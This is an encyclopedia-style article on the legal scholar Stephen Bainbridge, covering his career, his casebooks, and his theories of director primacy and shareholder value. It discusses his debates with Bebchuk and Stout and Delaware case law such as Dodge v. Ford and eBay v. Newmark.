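# Stephen Bainbridge: corporate law scholar and blogger

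## His career and the corporate law he works on

Stephen Bainbridge (born 1958) is an American legal scholar who writes about corporate law, the rules on who runs a company and what they owe its investors. He is the William D. Warren Distinguished Professor of Law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Scholars know him mainly for director primacy, his theory that the board of directors has final authority over a corporation's decisions, and for *The Profit Motive* (2023), his defense of shareholder value. Students are more likely to know him for his textbooks, and practicing lawyers for his long-running blog.

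Bainbridge earned a bachelor's degree at Western Maryland College in 1980, then a master's in chemistry in 1983 and a law degree in 1985 at the University of Virginia. In *The Daily Deal on Steve Bainbridge* (2007), a profile by Dan Slater that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reproduced, he says he switched to law after "a series of unfortunate lab accidents" led his research adviser to suggest a field without explosive chemicals.

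According to Slater, Bainbridge then spent two years in the Washington office of the law firm Arnold & Porter, on a team supporting a lobbying effort by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. He started teaching at the University of Illinois in 1988, three years after his degree. His published biographies do not cover the remaining year.

The biographies also give different dates for his move to UCLA. Slater's profile gives 1996, the year his Illinois post ended, while UCLA School of Law's faculty page, *Stephen M. Bainbridge*, lists him as faculty since 1997. 1997 is the better date because the school should know when his appointment began. He might have spent a year as a visitor first, which would explain both dates, but this is a guess.

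He has held visiting posts at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo (1999), Harvard Law School (2000–2001) and La Trobe University in Melbourne (2005 and 2007). He has been a member of the American Bar Association's Committee on Corporate Laws, which drafts the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that most states follow in some form. He was a fellow of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from 1994 to 1996, and the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists him as a past chair of its practice group on corporations and securities. He has also taught a course on Catholic social thought and the law, a subject he discusses in many of his articles.

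The Illinois class of 1990 voted him professor of the year, and in 2008 he won UCLA's Rutter Award for teaching. In his acceptance speech, *Reflections on Twenty Years of Law Teaching* (2008), he described giving up the Socratic method, in which a law professor questions students about a case instead of explaining it. He had concluded that the method at best trains people to think like litigators, while many of his students would spend their careers drafting contracts and closing deals. He instead lectured with slides and taught business and economics alongside legal doctrine. He also defended his subject, complaining that law schools treat corporate practice as morally second-rate. His advice to a student who wanted to reduce poverty was to become a corporate lawyer and help businesses grow.

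Gregory Sisk and Brian Leiter, who rank law professors by how often law journals cite them over a five-year window, placed Bainbridge third in corporate and securities law for 2013–2017 and 2016–2020, and fourth for 2019–2023. Their rankings count an article that cites him to refute him as much as one that follows him, and they do not count judges' reliance on his work. His rank also depends on the measure used. The Federalist Society's older biography lists him as tenth among legal authors by all-time downloads on SSRN, a site where academics post papers, and 55th by citations there.

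### Textbooks and insider trading

His best-known teaching book is the casebook *Business Associations*, a collection of edited court decisions with questions and problems. Bainbridge joined William Klein and Mark Ramseyer on the fourth edition, in 2000, and has edited the book alone since the eleventh, which West Academic (2021) issued in November 2021. The twelfth edition, *Business Associations, Cases and Materials on Agency, Partnerships, LLCs, and Corporations* (2024), came out in November 2024 with a 2025 copyright date, although his faculty page lists the 2025 edition as the twelfth in one place and the eleventh in another.

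The publisher says more than 100 law schools adopted the eleventh edition. According to his notes on the twelfth, Bainbridge cut a section on disclosure that took up over six percent of the text, because surveys found that almost nobody taught it. He added a section on controlling shareholders, those with enough votes or influence to direct the company. One case from earlier editions remains, although he finds it "quite tedious" and skips it in his own class.

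Two shorter books explain the law in continuous prose. *Corporate Law* (fifth edition, 2025) starts from the premise that many students struggle with the cases because they do not understand the business deals behind them. *Mergers and Acquisitions* (fourth edition, 2021) covers takeovers in a similar way. Bainbridge also wrote a separate book on takeovers with his UCLA colleague Iman Anabtawi, *Mergers and Acquisitions: A Transactional Perspective* (second edition, 2023). One course syllabus, *Business Associations* (Hayes, 2025), requires the casebook and Bainbridge's collection of statutes, and recommends two of the shorter texts.

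Bainbridge has written about insider trading since 1985, when he published a student article on a new federal penalty for it. Insider trading is the buying or selling of a company's shares on important information that the public does not have. The usual argument for banning it is that it is unfair to trade on something the other party cannot know. In his encyclopedia entry on insider trading, available at FindLaw, he observes that this argument has persuaded few scholars who apply economics to law. He instead justifies the ban as a way to protect a company's property. A mining company that strikes ore needs to keep quiet while it buys the neighboring land, and a geologist who trades on the news puts the secret at risk and takes value that the company paid to create. On this view, the ban resembles a law against theft, and merely possessing secret information does not make a trade wrongful.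 One difficulty is that owners can normally give their property away, which suggests that a company could let its managers trade on its secrets. Henry Manne, who opened the economic debate in the 1960s, would have let companies do this as a form of pay. The property argument also won't satisfy readers who think the real victim is the stranger on the other side of the trade.

### Who decides in a corporation

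A hypothetical bakery illustrates the law on which Bainbridge's arguments rest. Maria forms a corporation to run the bakery and buys 300 of the corporation's 1,000 shares. Forty neighbors buy the other 700. The corporation is a legal person, so it owns the ovens and owes the bank itself. If it fails, the shareholders normally lose only what they paid for their shares.

The shareholders elect the directors once a year, ordinarily with one vote per share. The board has the authority to manage the company. It decides whether to open a second shop, how much to borrow and whether to pay a dividend, and it hires the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. The neighbors cannot order the board to do any of this, even if all forty agree. They vote on a few other matters, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document), but they can usually only accept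 or reject what the board proposes. If they dislike how the directors run the bakery, they can sell their shares or elect someone else.

In *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (1991), Bainbridge wrote that voting rights usually matter little but matter a great deal in a fight for control. The article concerns dual-class stock, which gives some shares more votes than others. Such stock became popular in the 1980s as a defense against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer bypasses the managers and appeals directly to the shareholders. Of 44 listed companies that adopted such a plan between 1962 and 1984, 37 did so after January 1980.

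The typical plan looked even-handed but could shift voting control to one shareholder. Suppose the bakery gives shareholders one new Class B share for each share they already hold. A Class B share carries ten votes, and its holder cannot sell it without first converting it into an ordinary share with one vote. At first, Maria still has 30 percent of the votes, or 3,300 of 11,000. If the neighbors all convert and sell their Class B shares over the years while Maria keeps hers, she ends up with 3,300 of 4,700 votes, or 70 percent, though she still owns only 30 percent of the shares and has invested no more money.

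In July 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, adopted a rule that barred companies from the main stock markets if they cut existing shareholders' voting rights in this way. Bainbridge disclosed in his article that he had helped with a private lobbying effort during the rulemaking, probably the Business Roundtable campaign that Slater mentions. The Roundtable sued, and in June 1990 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the SEC had exceeded its powers.

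Bainbridge agreed with the court, though he did not think dual-class plans were harmless. The SEC had reasoned that scattered shareholders had no meaningful voice when managers put such a plan to them. Bainbridge thought the problem was the managers' conflict of interest, since they were proposing a plan that would keep them in office. State law had traditionally dealt with conflicts of interest, so this view also supported his conclusion about the SEC's authority. He told the agency much the same in 2007 in *The Scope of the SEC's Authority over Shareholder Voting Rights*, arguing that federal law should deal with disclosure and leave the substance of corporate governance to the states. Bainbridge had worked for one side, which is a reason to read his 1991 article with some care, but the court reached its result independently.

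The stock exchanges later added similar limits to their listing rules, and the argument continues. An August post at the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) reviewed the recapitalizations of the 1980s and called for another look at the exchanges' ban.

State law is central to corporate law because a company may incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. Most large listed American companies have chosen Delaware, so much of Bainbridge's work discusses Delaware court decisions.

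### What directors owe

The directors of a bakery corporation have wide power over other people's money, and the law imposes fiduciary duties on them. They must act with care and loyalty for the benefit of the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of care concerns how the board makes decisions, so before it signs a lease for a second shop, it should read the lease and look at the figures. A director who owns the building has a conflict of interest under the duty of loyalty, which concerns motive.

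Suppose the second shop fails and the bakery loses half its value. A neighbor sues and can easily show that the location was poor. Under the business judgment rule, the neighbor still loses if the directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, because a court will not then ask whether the decision was good. Judges have no particular skill at choosing shop sites, and directors who had to pay for every failed venture would stop taking risks that shareholders want them to take.

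The business judgment rule does not protect directors who make uninformed decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a standard case in corporate law courses, Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no preparation. Within about a year, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to waive directors' liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. Most large companies adopted the waiver. It does not cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, which are now the subject of most serious litigation.

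When a director has a conflict, as the landlord on the bakery's board does, and no disinterested directors or shareholders have approved the deal, the court stops deferring to the board and asks whether the terms and the bargaining were fair to the company. The concern is greater with a controlling shareholder. Maria can choose the whole board with her 70 percent of the votes, so if the bakery buys its flour from another of her businesses, the directors negotiating with her owe her their seats. Delaware therefore places fiduciary duties on her as well. In 2025 its legislature made such deals easier to defend. Except in buyouts that take a company private, approval by a committee of independent directors or by a vote of the other shareholders can now be enough, if it meets the statute's conditions. Bainbridge published a long analysis of that law the same year, with proposals for improving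 it.

When directors harm the company, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must generally show that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Delaware's current test comes from a 2021 case over Facebook's stock, *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg*, which Bainbridge added to the twelfth edition of his casebook.

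### Three kinds of corporation

The shareholders of a business corporation elect its board and are entitled to whatever the corporation pays out. Bainbridge believes directors should aim for the shareholders' long-run financial benefit. Scholars who favor stakeholder theory want directors to also weigh the interests of employees, customers and others.

She could instead have set up a nonprofit corporation to teach baking to people leaving prison. It may sell bread and even run a surplus, but it has no owners entitled to the profits and must spend the money on its stated purpose. Its directors have a duty to serve that purpose. In many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their successors, so no outside voters can remove them. If they misuse charitable money, the state attorney general has the clearest power to step in, but has few staff to oversee many charities. A nonprofit may also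 own shares in an ordinary company and vote them like any other shareholder.

The public benefit corporation, which Delaware introduced in 2013, is a for-profit company with shareholders, dividends and a board that the shareholders elect. Its charter names a public benefit, such as training former prisoners, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statute does not specify how much weight each deserves. It protects directors who strike the balance on an informed basis, without a conflict, and in a way that some person of sound judgment could approve. This protection is close to the business judgment rule.

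The trainees cannot sue if the board neglects them. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how the board balances competing interests, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In Maria's original bakery, that is 20 shares, slightly more than the average neighbor owns.

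## Who should decide: his case for the board

Under Delaware's corporation statute, a board manages or directs every company's business, and all but one of the other states have a similar provision. Bainbridge calls this arrangement director primacy. He developed the theory in articles published mainly in 2002 and 2003, and restated it in his 2008 book, *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice*.

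Bainbridge wrote in the preface that he wanted to understand the statutes, not to reform them. He assumes corporate law tends toward efficiency. States earn money from incorporations, and managers who need capital have a reason to pick a state whose rules investors like. If the assumption is right, a rule that almost every state has adopted probably serves investors well. Bainbridge concedes that other scholars strongly contest it. One reason for doubt is that managers usually choose the state, and some will prefer rules that protect their jobs.

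### Authority and accountability

Bainbridge separates the question of who should make a company's decisions from the question of who should benefit from them. Under his theory, director primacy, the board decides for the benefit of the shareholders. Under shareholder primacy, directors are the shareholders' agents, and shareholders have the final say. In Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout's team production theory, the board is in charge but must balance the claims of everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees. Under managerialism, the top executives run the company and the board is a figurehead. Bainbridge can therefore agree with an advocate of shareholder power about what a company is for but disagree about who should run it.

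In *The Board of Directors as Nexus of Contracts* (2002), Bainbridge started from a common description of the company in economics, as a web of contracts among the people who supply its money, labor and materials, and placed the board at the center of that web. On this view, the board hires capital from shareholders much as it hires labor from employees. The bakery's board would have had the power to run the business from the start, rather than receiving it from Maria's forty neighbors. Bainbridge paired the two ideas again in the title of a 2025 work, *Board-Centric Contractarianism*.

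Bainbridge next draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who distinguished two ways organizations make decisions. Members can combine their individual views (consensus), or they can send information to a central body whose decisions bind everyone (authority). Consensus takes little effort when the members know roughly the same things and have similar interests, as three partners in a shop might. In his essay for the *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance* (2014), Bainbridge argues that the shareholders of a large company do not meet these conditions. Some plan to sell next month and others to hold for decades. They pay different tax rates, so they disagree about dividends.

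Most shareholders have little reason to study the company. Suppose a woman owns $5,000 of its stock and believes that the right decision would raise the price by 2 percent. Her vote would gain her $100 only if it changed the result, which it almost never will, so it makes no sense for her to spend a weekend reading the company's filings. Bainbridge concludes that shareholders will prefer to hand decisions permanently to a smaller group.

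Bainbridge accepts that someone still has to stop directors from shirking or enriching themselves. But he agrees with Arrow that whoever reviews every decision ends up making the decisions. If the neighbors could overrule the bakery's board about the second shop, the board would have to propose a shop the neighbors liked, so the neighbors would in effect be choosing. He thinks this holds even if shareholders review only the major decisions. Holding directors accountable therefore takes away some of their authority, and he regards the tension between accountability and authority as the main problem of corporate governance. The business judgment rule fits this view because it keeps courts from becoming the reviewer.

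Bainbridge shows that review reduces a board's authority, but not by how much. A power that shareholders seldom use might take little authority from the board and still make it behave. The law professors Hayden and Bodie object that defenders of the board confuse how closely a board should answer to its voters with who those voters should be. A board that employees helped to elect could have just as much freedom. Bainbridge therefore needs a separate argument for giving only shareholders the vote, and he argues that making a board answer to several constituencies is inefficient.

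### Why a group

Arrow's argument calls for a central decision-maker, but this could be one person. Companies are hierarchies in which each manager reports to another, yet the top of the hierarchy is a committee whose members have no power to act alone. In *Why a Board?* (2002), Bainbridge complained that corporate law scholars had largely ignored the question of why a committee is in charge rather than one person.

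Bainbridge favors a board partly because its members watch each other. If a chief executive had final authority, someone would have to watch the chief executive, and someone else would have to watch that person. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had proposed that the final monitor should be whoever keeps the income left after everyone else has been paid, since that person loses money when others slack. In a listed company, this means the shareholders, who are badly placed to watch anybody. With a board, a dishonest manager would have to win over several directors, who care what their colleagues think of them.

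He also argues that groups make better decisions than individuals, and he describes the experiments behind this claim at length. In a 1932 study, Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to undergraduates and found that teams of four solved a larger share than individuals did. The teams were good at catching mistakes. Other members were three times as likely to reject a suggestion as the person who made it, and teams rejected five wrong suggestions for every right one.

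The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students draw balls from a computerized urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. Within the first ten draws, the mix shifted to 70 percent of one color, and the students had to guess which color, losing points for every draw they made after the change. Groups of five guessed correctly 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for individuals, and were no slower.

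Frederick Miner's experiment was closer to a board's work. He asked 69 groups of four business students to imagine surviving a plane crash in winter and to rank 15 items by usefulness, then compared their rankings with those of military experts. The groups did better than their average member but tended to do worse than their best one. Handing the decision to the best member would require identifying that person, and when Miner asked the groups to do so, they did little better than chance. Bainbridge infers that shareholders would also struggle to pick an ideal autocrat. That stretches the result, because a company choosing a chief executive can look at a career of several decades, while Miner's students had one exercise to go on.

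Larry Michaelsen and his colleagues followed 222 student groups through a course in which students took tests alone and then as a group. The average score was 74.2 for individuals, 82.6 for the best member of each group and 89.9 for the groups, and 215 of the 222 groups beat their best member. However, some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

Bainbridge acknowledges many of the limits. Most of these problems had a correct answer, whereas a board deciding whether to buy a competitor may never learn what the right decision was. Individuals beat groups at brainstorming, though he replies that boards mostly judge plans that managers bring to them. People also make less effort in groups. In a 1913 study of rope pulling, members of groups of eight used only 49 percent of their individual strength. Members of close, polite groups may also suppress doubts to preserve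 harmony. Bainbridge considers this failure, known as groupthink, a major obstacle to director primacy in practice.

A bigger gap is that the students had the same information whether they worked alone or together. A chief executive works on the company all day, while directors of the largest multinationals spend about 17 hours a month on it and learn most of what they know secondhand (Alces 2011, *Beyond the Board of Directors*). A fairer experiment would compare a group that meets occasionally with one person who works on the problem full time. The research supports having a committee check a leader's plans more than it supports giving the committee the final say. Krause, Withers and Waller (2025), in *Reducing Bias Through Board Decision-Making*, wrote that it remains unclear what effective board decision-making consists of.

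### A takeover bid

The dispute over final authority matters most in a hostile takeover. Suppose Maria's bakery has grown into a listed chain in which no shareholder owns more than a few percent. Its shares trade at $40. A competitor offers $52, and holders of 70 percent of the shares want to accept. The nine directors believe that their expansion plan will make the shares worth $60 in three years. They refuse the offer and adopt a poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount if the bidder's stake passes a set limit. The competitor can't afford to pass that limit while the pill is in place, so it must replace the directors.

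The chain also has a staggered board, so only three of its nine seats come up for election each year. The competitor wins all three in the spring, but the other six directors still refuse to sell, so the competitor must win again a year later to gain a majority.

Under a strict version of shareholder primacy, the board should have stepped aside when the offer arrived, because the shares belong to the shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian proposed a milder rule, under which courts would stop managers from blocking a bid after they lose one election over it. The six directors would then have to give way in the spring.

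In *Director primacy in corporate takeovers* (2002), Bainbridge accepted their finding that staggered boards had spread mainly as a takeover defense, but not their remedy. Under his theory, the directors may keep refusing the bid if they honestly believe that shareholders will do better under the plan. But they have a conflict of interest, since they would probably lose their seats in a sale, so a court should look at their motives. Delaware's courts do something close to this, asking whether the board had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and whether its defense was proportionate. If the directors are wrong to refuse, the bidder leaves and the shares may fall back to $40, but under shareholder primacy, the shareholders would sell their shares for $52 even if the directors were right that they were worth $60.

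A real case resembled this example. Air Products bid for Airgas, a distributor of industrial gases, and in 2010 won three seats on its staggered board. The three new directors studied the company's figures and agreed with the others that the final offer, $70 a share, was too low. In 2011 a Delaware court let the board keep its pill, and in 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share. The case supports Bainbridge's view, particularly because the bidder's nominees changed their minds once they had the information. But the stock market also rose by about half in those years, and other boards have turned down offers that their shareholders never saw again.

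### The exchange with Bebchuk

Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, made a broader argument in *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2005). Shareholders cannot initiate a change to the charter or the state of incorporation, and he argued that their power to replace directors is too weak to secure rules that managers dislike. A shareholder who challenges the board pays for the election campaign but shares any gains with every other shareholder. Shareholders who think the directors run the business well may also hesitate to remove them over a staggered board.

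Bebchuk therefore proposed letting shareholders initiate and adopt changes to the rules, perhaps only if the changes passed at two annual meetings in a row. Shareholders could then use this power to give themselves a say over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company or a large dividend. He expected most of the benefit to come without any vote, because directors who knew that shareholders could act would try to keep them satisfied. This proposal largely avoids Arrow's problem of information, because an investor can judge whether directors should face election every year without knowing the details of the company's business.

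Bainbridge replied in *Director Primacy and Shareholder Disempowerment* (2006). He accepted that shareholders are weak and welcomed Bebchuk's account as further evidence for his own theory. But he objected that the power to review decisions shifts authority from the board to the reviewer, and that under Bebchuk's plan the power to change rules could grow into power over business decisions. He also argued that if investors valued more power, founders would offer it to get a higher price when they first sell shares to the public, but founders rarely do.

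That argument is flawed because founders of Delaware companies could not have offered exactly what Bebchuk wanted. Delaware requires the board's approval for any charter amendment. A charter that suited a young company may also suit it badly twenty years later, when the board can veto changes.

Most large investors are passive, but Bainbridge also worried that the active ones, such as union and public employee pension funds, might use the new power to extract favors at other shareholders' expense. Stout, who disagreed with him about whose interests directors should serve, also took the board's side against Bebchuk. She thought that board control gives managers more room to shirk but benefits shareholders overall by making decisions better informed. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, also replied to Bebchuk. Bebchuk (2006) answered him and Bainbridge together in *Letting Shareholders Set the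 Rules*.

Both men want shareholders to prosper, so their disagreement is largely a factual one about whether companies do better or worse when shareholders intervene. Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang (2015) studied about 2,000 interventions by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2007 and found no sign that the companies did worse over the following five years. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure (2019) found that the long-run gains in share price came from the smallest fifth of target companies, worth $22 million on average. When they weighted companies by size, the returns were indistinguishable from zero, and they found no evidence of harm either.

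These results count against the stronger warnings about activists, but they give little support to Bebchuk's proposal. The funds worked within existing law, by persuading directors or threatening to replace them, so nobody has observed the regime he wanted.

Later events also undercut Lucian Bebchuk's claim that shareholders needed new powers to change the rules. From 2012 his Harvard project pressed large companies to give up their staggered boards. Within three years, as George Georgiev recounts in the *Micro-Symposium*, about two-thirds of the S&P 500 companies that had one at the start of 2012 had dropped it, with their boards' agreement. This is awkward for Bainbridge too, since it suggests that many investors had not been content with the charters they bought into.

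### Boards in practice

CNNMoney's *Is corporate governance really broken?* (2006) relayed an objection from the law professor Franklin Gevurtz that top management, rather than the board, is the group that makes the main decisions at most large corporations. If groups decide better than individuals, that might be an argument for a strong executive team.

Bainbridge answered in the 2008 book that boards were changing. They had become smaller, met more often, owned more stock and included more directors from outside the company, partly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. He also argued that boards could prevent expensive mistakes. Managers at the tobacco and food company RJR Nabisco spent millions of dollars on a smokeless cigarette before telling the directors, and the product failed. Bainbridge thinks an informed board might have stopped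 it. But the story also shows how easily managers could withhold information from a board. In a review of the book, Stewart (2009) said the theory's relevance depends on whether boards are still rubber stamps, because if they are, director primacy is little more than managerialism.

In *Corporate Governance After the Financial Crisis* (2012), Bainbridge criticized Congress for using Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to impose uniform rules in an area that the states had governed, and for weakening boards. Dodd-Frank, for example, gave shareholders a vote on executives' pay. Georgiev thinks such laws changed less than people supposed. The vote on pay is only advisory, and courts have refused to let a negative vote overcome the business judgment rule. In his view, federal law gave investors better information for trading and left the board's powers mostly intact.

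In *Outsourcing the Board* (2018), Bainbridge and Henderson argued that a company should be able to hire a firm to act as its board, as it hires a firm to audit its accounts. Shareholders would elect the firm, which could assign accountants, engineers or industry specialists to a problem and keep a permanent staff working on it. Because the firm would serve many companies, it would have a reputation to protect and enough money to be worth suing. Delaware law doesn't allow this arrangement because it requires every director to be a human being.

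The proposal responds to the weakness Alces identified, since a firm could spend far more than 17 hours a month on a client. It leaves final authority with the board and changes only who supplies the members. But a firm that wanted to keep its contract might be reluctant to confront a chief executive who influenced the renewal. The comparison with auditors illustrates this risk, since Enron paid its auditor large fees and the auditor approved misleading accounts.

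### Controlling shareholders

Arrow's argument assumes that shareholders are scattered and know little, so it does not apply to Maria, who holds 70 percent of the votes and has every reason to study the business. Bainbridge says a controlling shareholder partly solves the problem of monitoring managers, because she will watch them closely, but creates a new one because she may enrich herself at the other shareholders' expense.

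In *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, Bainbridge (2024) argued that Delaware's courts had become too suspicious of controlling shareholders. Judges were increasingly willing to treat someone with well under half the votes as a controller and to ask whether a deal was entirely fair to the company. That test is expensive to meet and usually prevents early dismissal of a lawsuit. The best-known example is Elon Musk, who owned about 22 percent of Tesla when it approved a pay plan for him later worth more than $50 billion. A Delaware judge found that he controlled the company for purposes of the pay plan and struck it down in 2024, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the plan in December 2025.

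Bainbridge wanted the courts to define a controller more narrowly and to let approval by independent directors or other shareholders protect a deal more easily. He also wanted to revive a threshold test from *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), under which a court reviews fairness only if the controller gets a benefit that the other shareholders don't share and that comes at their expense. If Maria has the bakery pay a large dividend because she needs cash, the neighbors receive their portion too, so the court should defer to the board. If the bakery overpays for flour from her mill, only Maria gains, so the court should examine the price.

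Bainbridge would have courts hold that a controller always owes fiduciary duties to minority shareholders, but would limit how often they apply the toughest test. *Control and its Discontents* (2025) also finds the courts too strict, but argues for limiting the duties themselves, especially when controllers act as shareholders.

Part of Bainbridge's evidence came from off-the-record interviews with prominent lawyers, who told him that companies were thinking of leaving Delaware. Readers cannot check anonymous remarks, and lawyers who advise controllers benefit from rules that are friendlier to controllers. But he also spoke to lawyers who sue controllers, and one of them joked that other chief executives might follow Musk out of the state.

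Bainbridge had written that the legislature should consider acting if the courts did not, and in March 2025 it passed Senate Bill 21, which made controllers' deals easier to defend. Before then, a controller with a conflict needed approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders to avoid fairness review, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*. Under the new law, a shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect a majority of the board must also hold at least one-third of the votes to count as a controller. A person in Musk's position at Tesla would fall below that threshold.

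The bill therefore moved toward his article's position on both the definition of control and the approval of deals, though his later analysis of it proposed further improvements. Critics of the reforms include Temple Law School's *Corporate Due Process*, which describes the state's 2024 and 2025 amendments as a response to Musk's efforts to punish the Delaware courts. The new rules also depend heavily on independent directors, whom a controller like Maria could still vote out at the next election.

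## Whom the corporation should serve: his case for shareholder value

Under director primacy, directors make the corporation's decisions, and Bainbridge thinks they should make them for the shareholders' long-run financial benefit, a rule known as shareholder value maximization. He defended the rule in his 1993 paper *In Defense of the Shareholder Wealth Maximization Norm*, a reply to the ethicist Ronald Green, and made the full case thirty years later in *The Profit Motive*.

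Bainbridge argues that American corporate law requires directors to put shareholders first, and that it should. Readers can check the first claim against statutes and court decisions, but the second depends on how companies would behave under another rule, so they could accept one and reject the other.

The rule is milder than its critics sometimes suggest, since the board of Maria's bakery may pay generous wages or sponsor a school if it expects shareholders to gain in the long run. In *Beyond Profit Motives*, a review of the book, William Moon (2024) notes that Bainbridge chose "value" over "profit" to avoid caricatures. The rule matters when one group can gain only at another's expense, because directors must then favor the shareholders.

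### Dodge v. Ford

The best-known authority for the legal claim is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford owned about 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company and dominated its board. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who made engines for Ford, owned 5 percent each. In 1913 they used their Ford dividends to help start a rival car company.

In the 1916 fiscal year, Ford's company earned almost $60 million on sales of $207 million. It had paid $41 million in special dividends over the years but stopped after October 1915, and by the next summer it held more than $52 million in cash. Ford wanted to use the money to cut the price of his cars and build an enormous plant at River Rouge, Michigan. The Dodge brothers sued to stop the plant and force a dividend, and the trial court granted both requests.

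In *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (2022), Bainbridge sets out the business case that Ford could have made for his plans but never did. Repeated price cuts had helped raise the company's share of the new-car market from 9.7 percent in 1909 to 42.4 percent in 1917. In 1914 Ford had doubled his workers' minimum pay to $5 a day, and annual staff turnover fell from over 400 percent to 50 percent, then to 15 percent after a year. Courts at the time allowed companies to spend money on employees when it helped the business.

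Ford testified that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible "and incidentally to make money." Kawaguchi, who introduces the historical sources on the case, quotes the law professor Todd Henderson as saying that few corporate defendants have testified so badly.

The Michigan court believed Ford. It let him build the plant because judges are not business experts, but it upheld the order to pay a dividend. It wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." Directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it with another.

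### The exchange with Stout

Lynn Stout, then Bainbridge's colleague at UCLA, wanted law professors to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. Legal History Blog's *Stout on Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford (1919)* (2007) announced her paper in September 2007, and Bainbridge was discussing it on his own blog by the following February, according to Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Is Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. Still Good Law* (2008). He published his full reply in 2022, after her death.

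Stout considered the famous sentence dictum, an offhand remark that later courts need not follow because the judges did not need it to decide the case. She thought the case was really about a controlling shareholder mistreating minority shareholders. She added that the case was old, that modern courts, particularly Delaware's, did not follow it, and that companies almost never write shareholder value into their charters.

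Bainbridge answered the point about dictum in a 2022 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The court could order a dividend only if Ford's board had abused its discretion, and it found an abuse because the board was running the company mainly for other people's benefit. That finding presupposes that the board should have run it mainly for the shareholders, so the sentence was necessary to the result.

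This is a good account of the reasoning the judges gave, but Stout's reading also has some support in the opinion. The judges contrasted Ford's supposed duties to the public with what he and his fellow directors owed to "protesting, minority stockholders." They could have ordered the same dividend on the narrower ground that a controlling shareholder was withholding cash from two investors who were also competitors.

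Bainbridge also relies on newer cases. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned 28.4 percent of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a service to its users. They adopted a poison pill to protect that culture, and a Delaware court struck it down. The judge wrote that the "Inc." in a company's name must at least mean a commitment to promote value for stockholders. Under *Revlon* (1986), a board selling control of a company must seek the best price for its shareholders. Stout called *Revlon* a dead letter, but Bainbridge replies that it applies to most friendly takeovers of Delaware's public companies.

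*Dodge* and *eBay* were fights among a handful of owners, and *Revlon* applies when a company is for sale. None of these cases involved an ordinary business decision by the board of a large listed company. For such decisions, Bainbridge relies heavily on what Delaware's judges have written outside court. Leo Strine, then the state's chief justice, wrote in 2015 that directors must make stockholder welfare their sole end, within the limits of their legal discretion. Strine's statement is particularly useful to Bainbridge because Strine has also argued for bringing environmental and social concerns into corporate governance, so he was not simply describing the law he would like.

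Bainbridge's argument from charters is weaker. He says companies don't mention shareholder value in their charters because it is the default rule, and that their failure to opt out suggests they are content with it. But a silent charter would look the same if the default were to balance everyone's interests, and Bainbridge acknowledges that companies tend to keep whatever default they are given.

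Ann Lipton (2024), reviewing the book in *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, thinks Bainbridge gives too little attention to cases in which directors owe duties to the corporation as distinct from its shareholders. She still finds his conclusion about solvent Delaware public companies hard to dispute.

### A duty that courts rarely enforce

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley controlled the company and was said to care more about the neighborhood than about profit. An Illinois court dismissed the suit after suggesting reasons day games might be profitable in the long run. Wrigley won because the court would not inquire into his motives. Ford's stated motives, which the judges in his case believed, were part of the reason he lost.

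In most cases courts now defer to the board, as in *Wrigley*, because of the business judgment rule. A board that wants to favor its workers can usually do so if it mentions some future benefit to shareholders. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, concludes that managers have legal discretion to give up profits for the public good. He thinks they would have it even if the law's only goal were profit, because courts can't leave managers free to run the business well without also leaving them some room to be generous.

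Bainbridge replies that a court applying the business judgment rule declines to decide whether the directors did their duty, which is different from deciding that they had no duty. Similarly, a driver who speeds on a road without police is still breaking the law. Courts also set the rule aside in some important cases, including *Revlon* and *eBay*.

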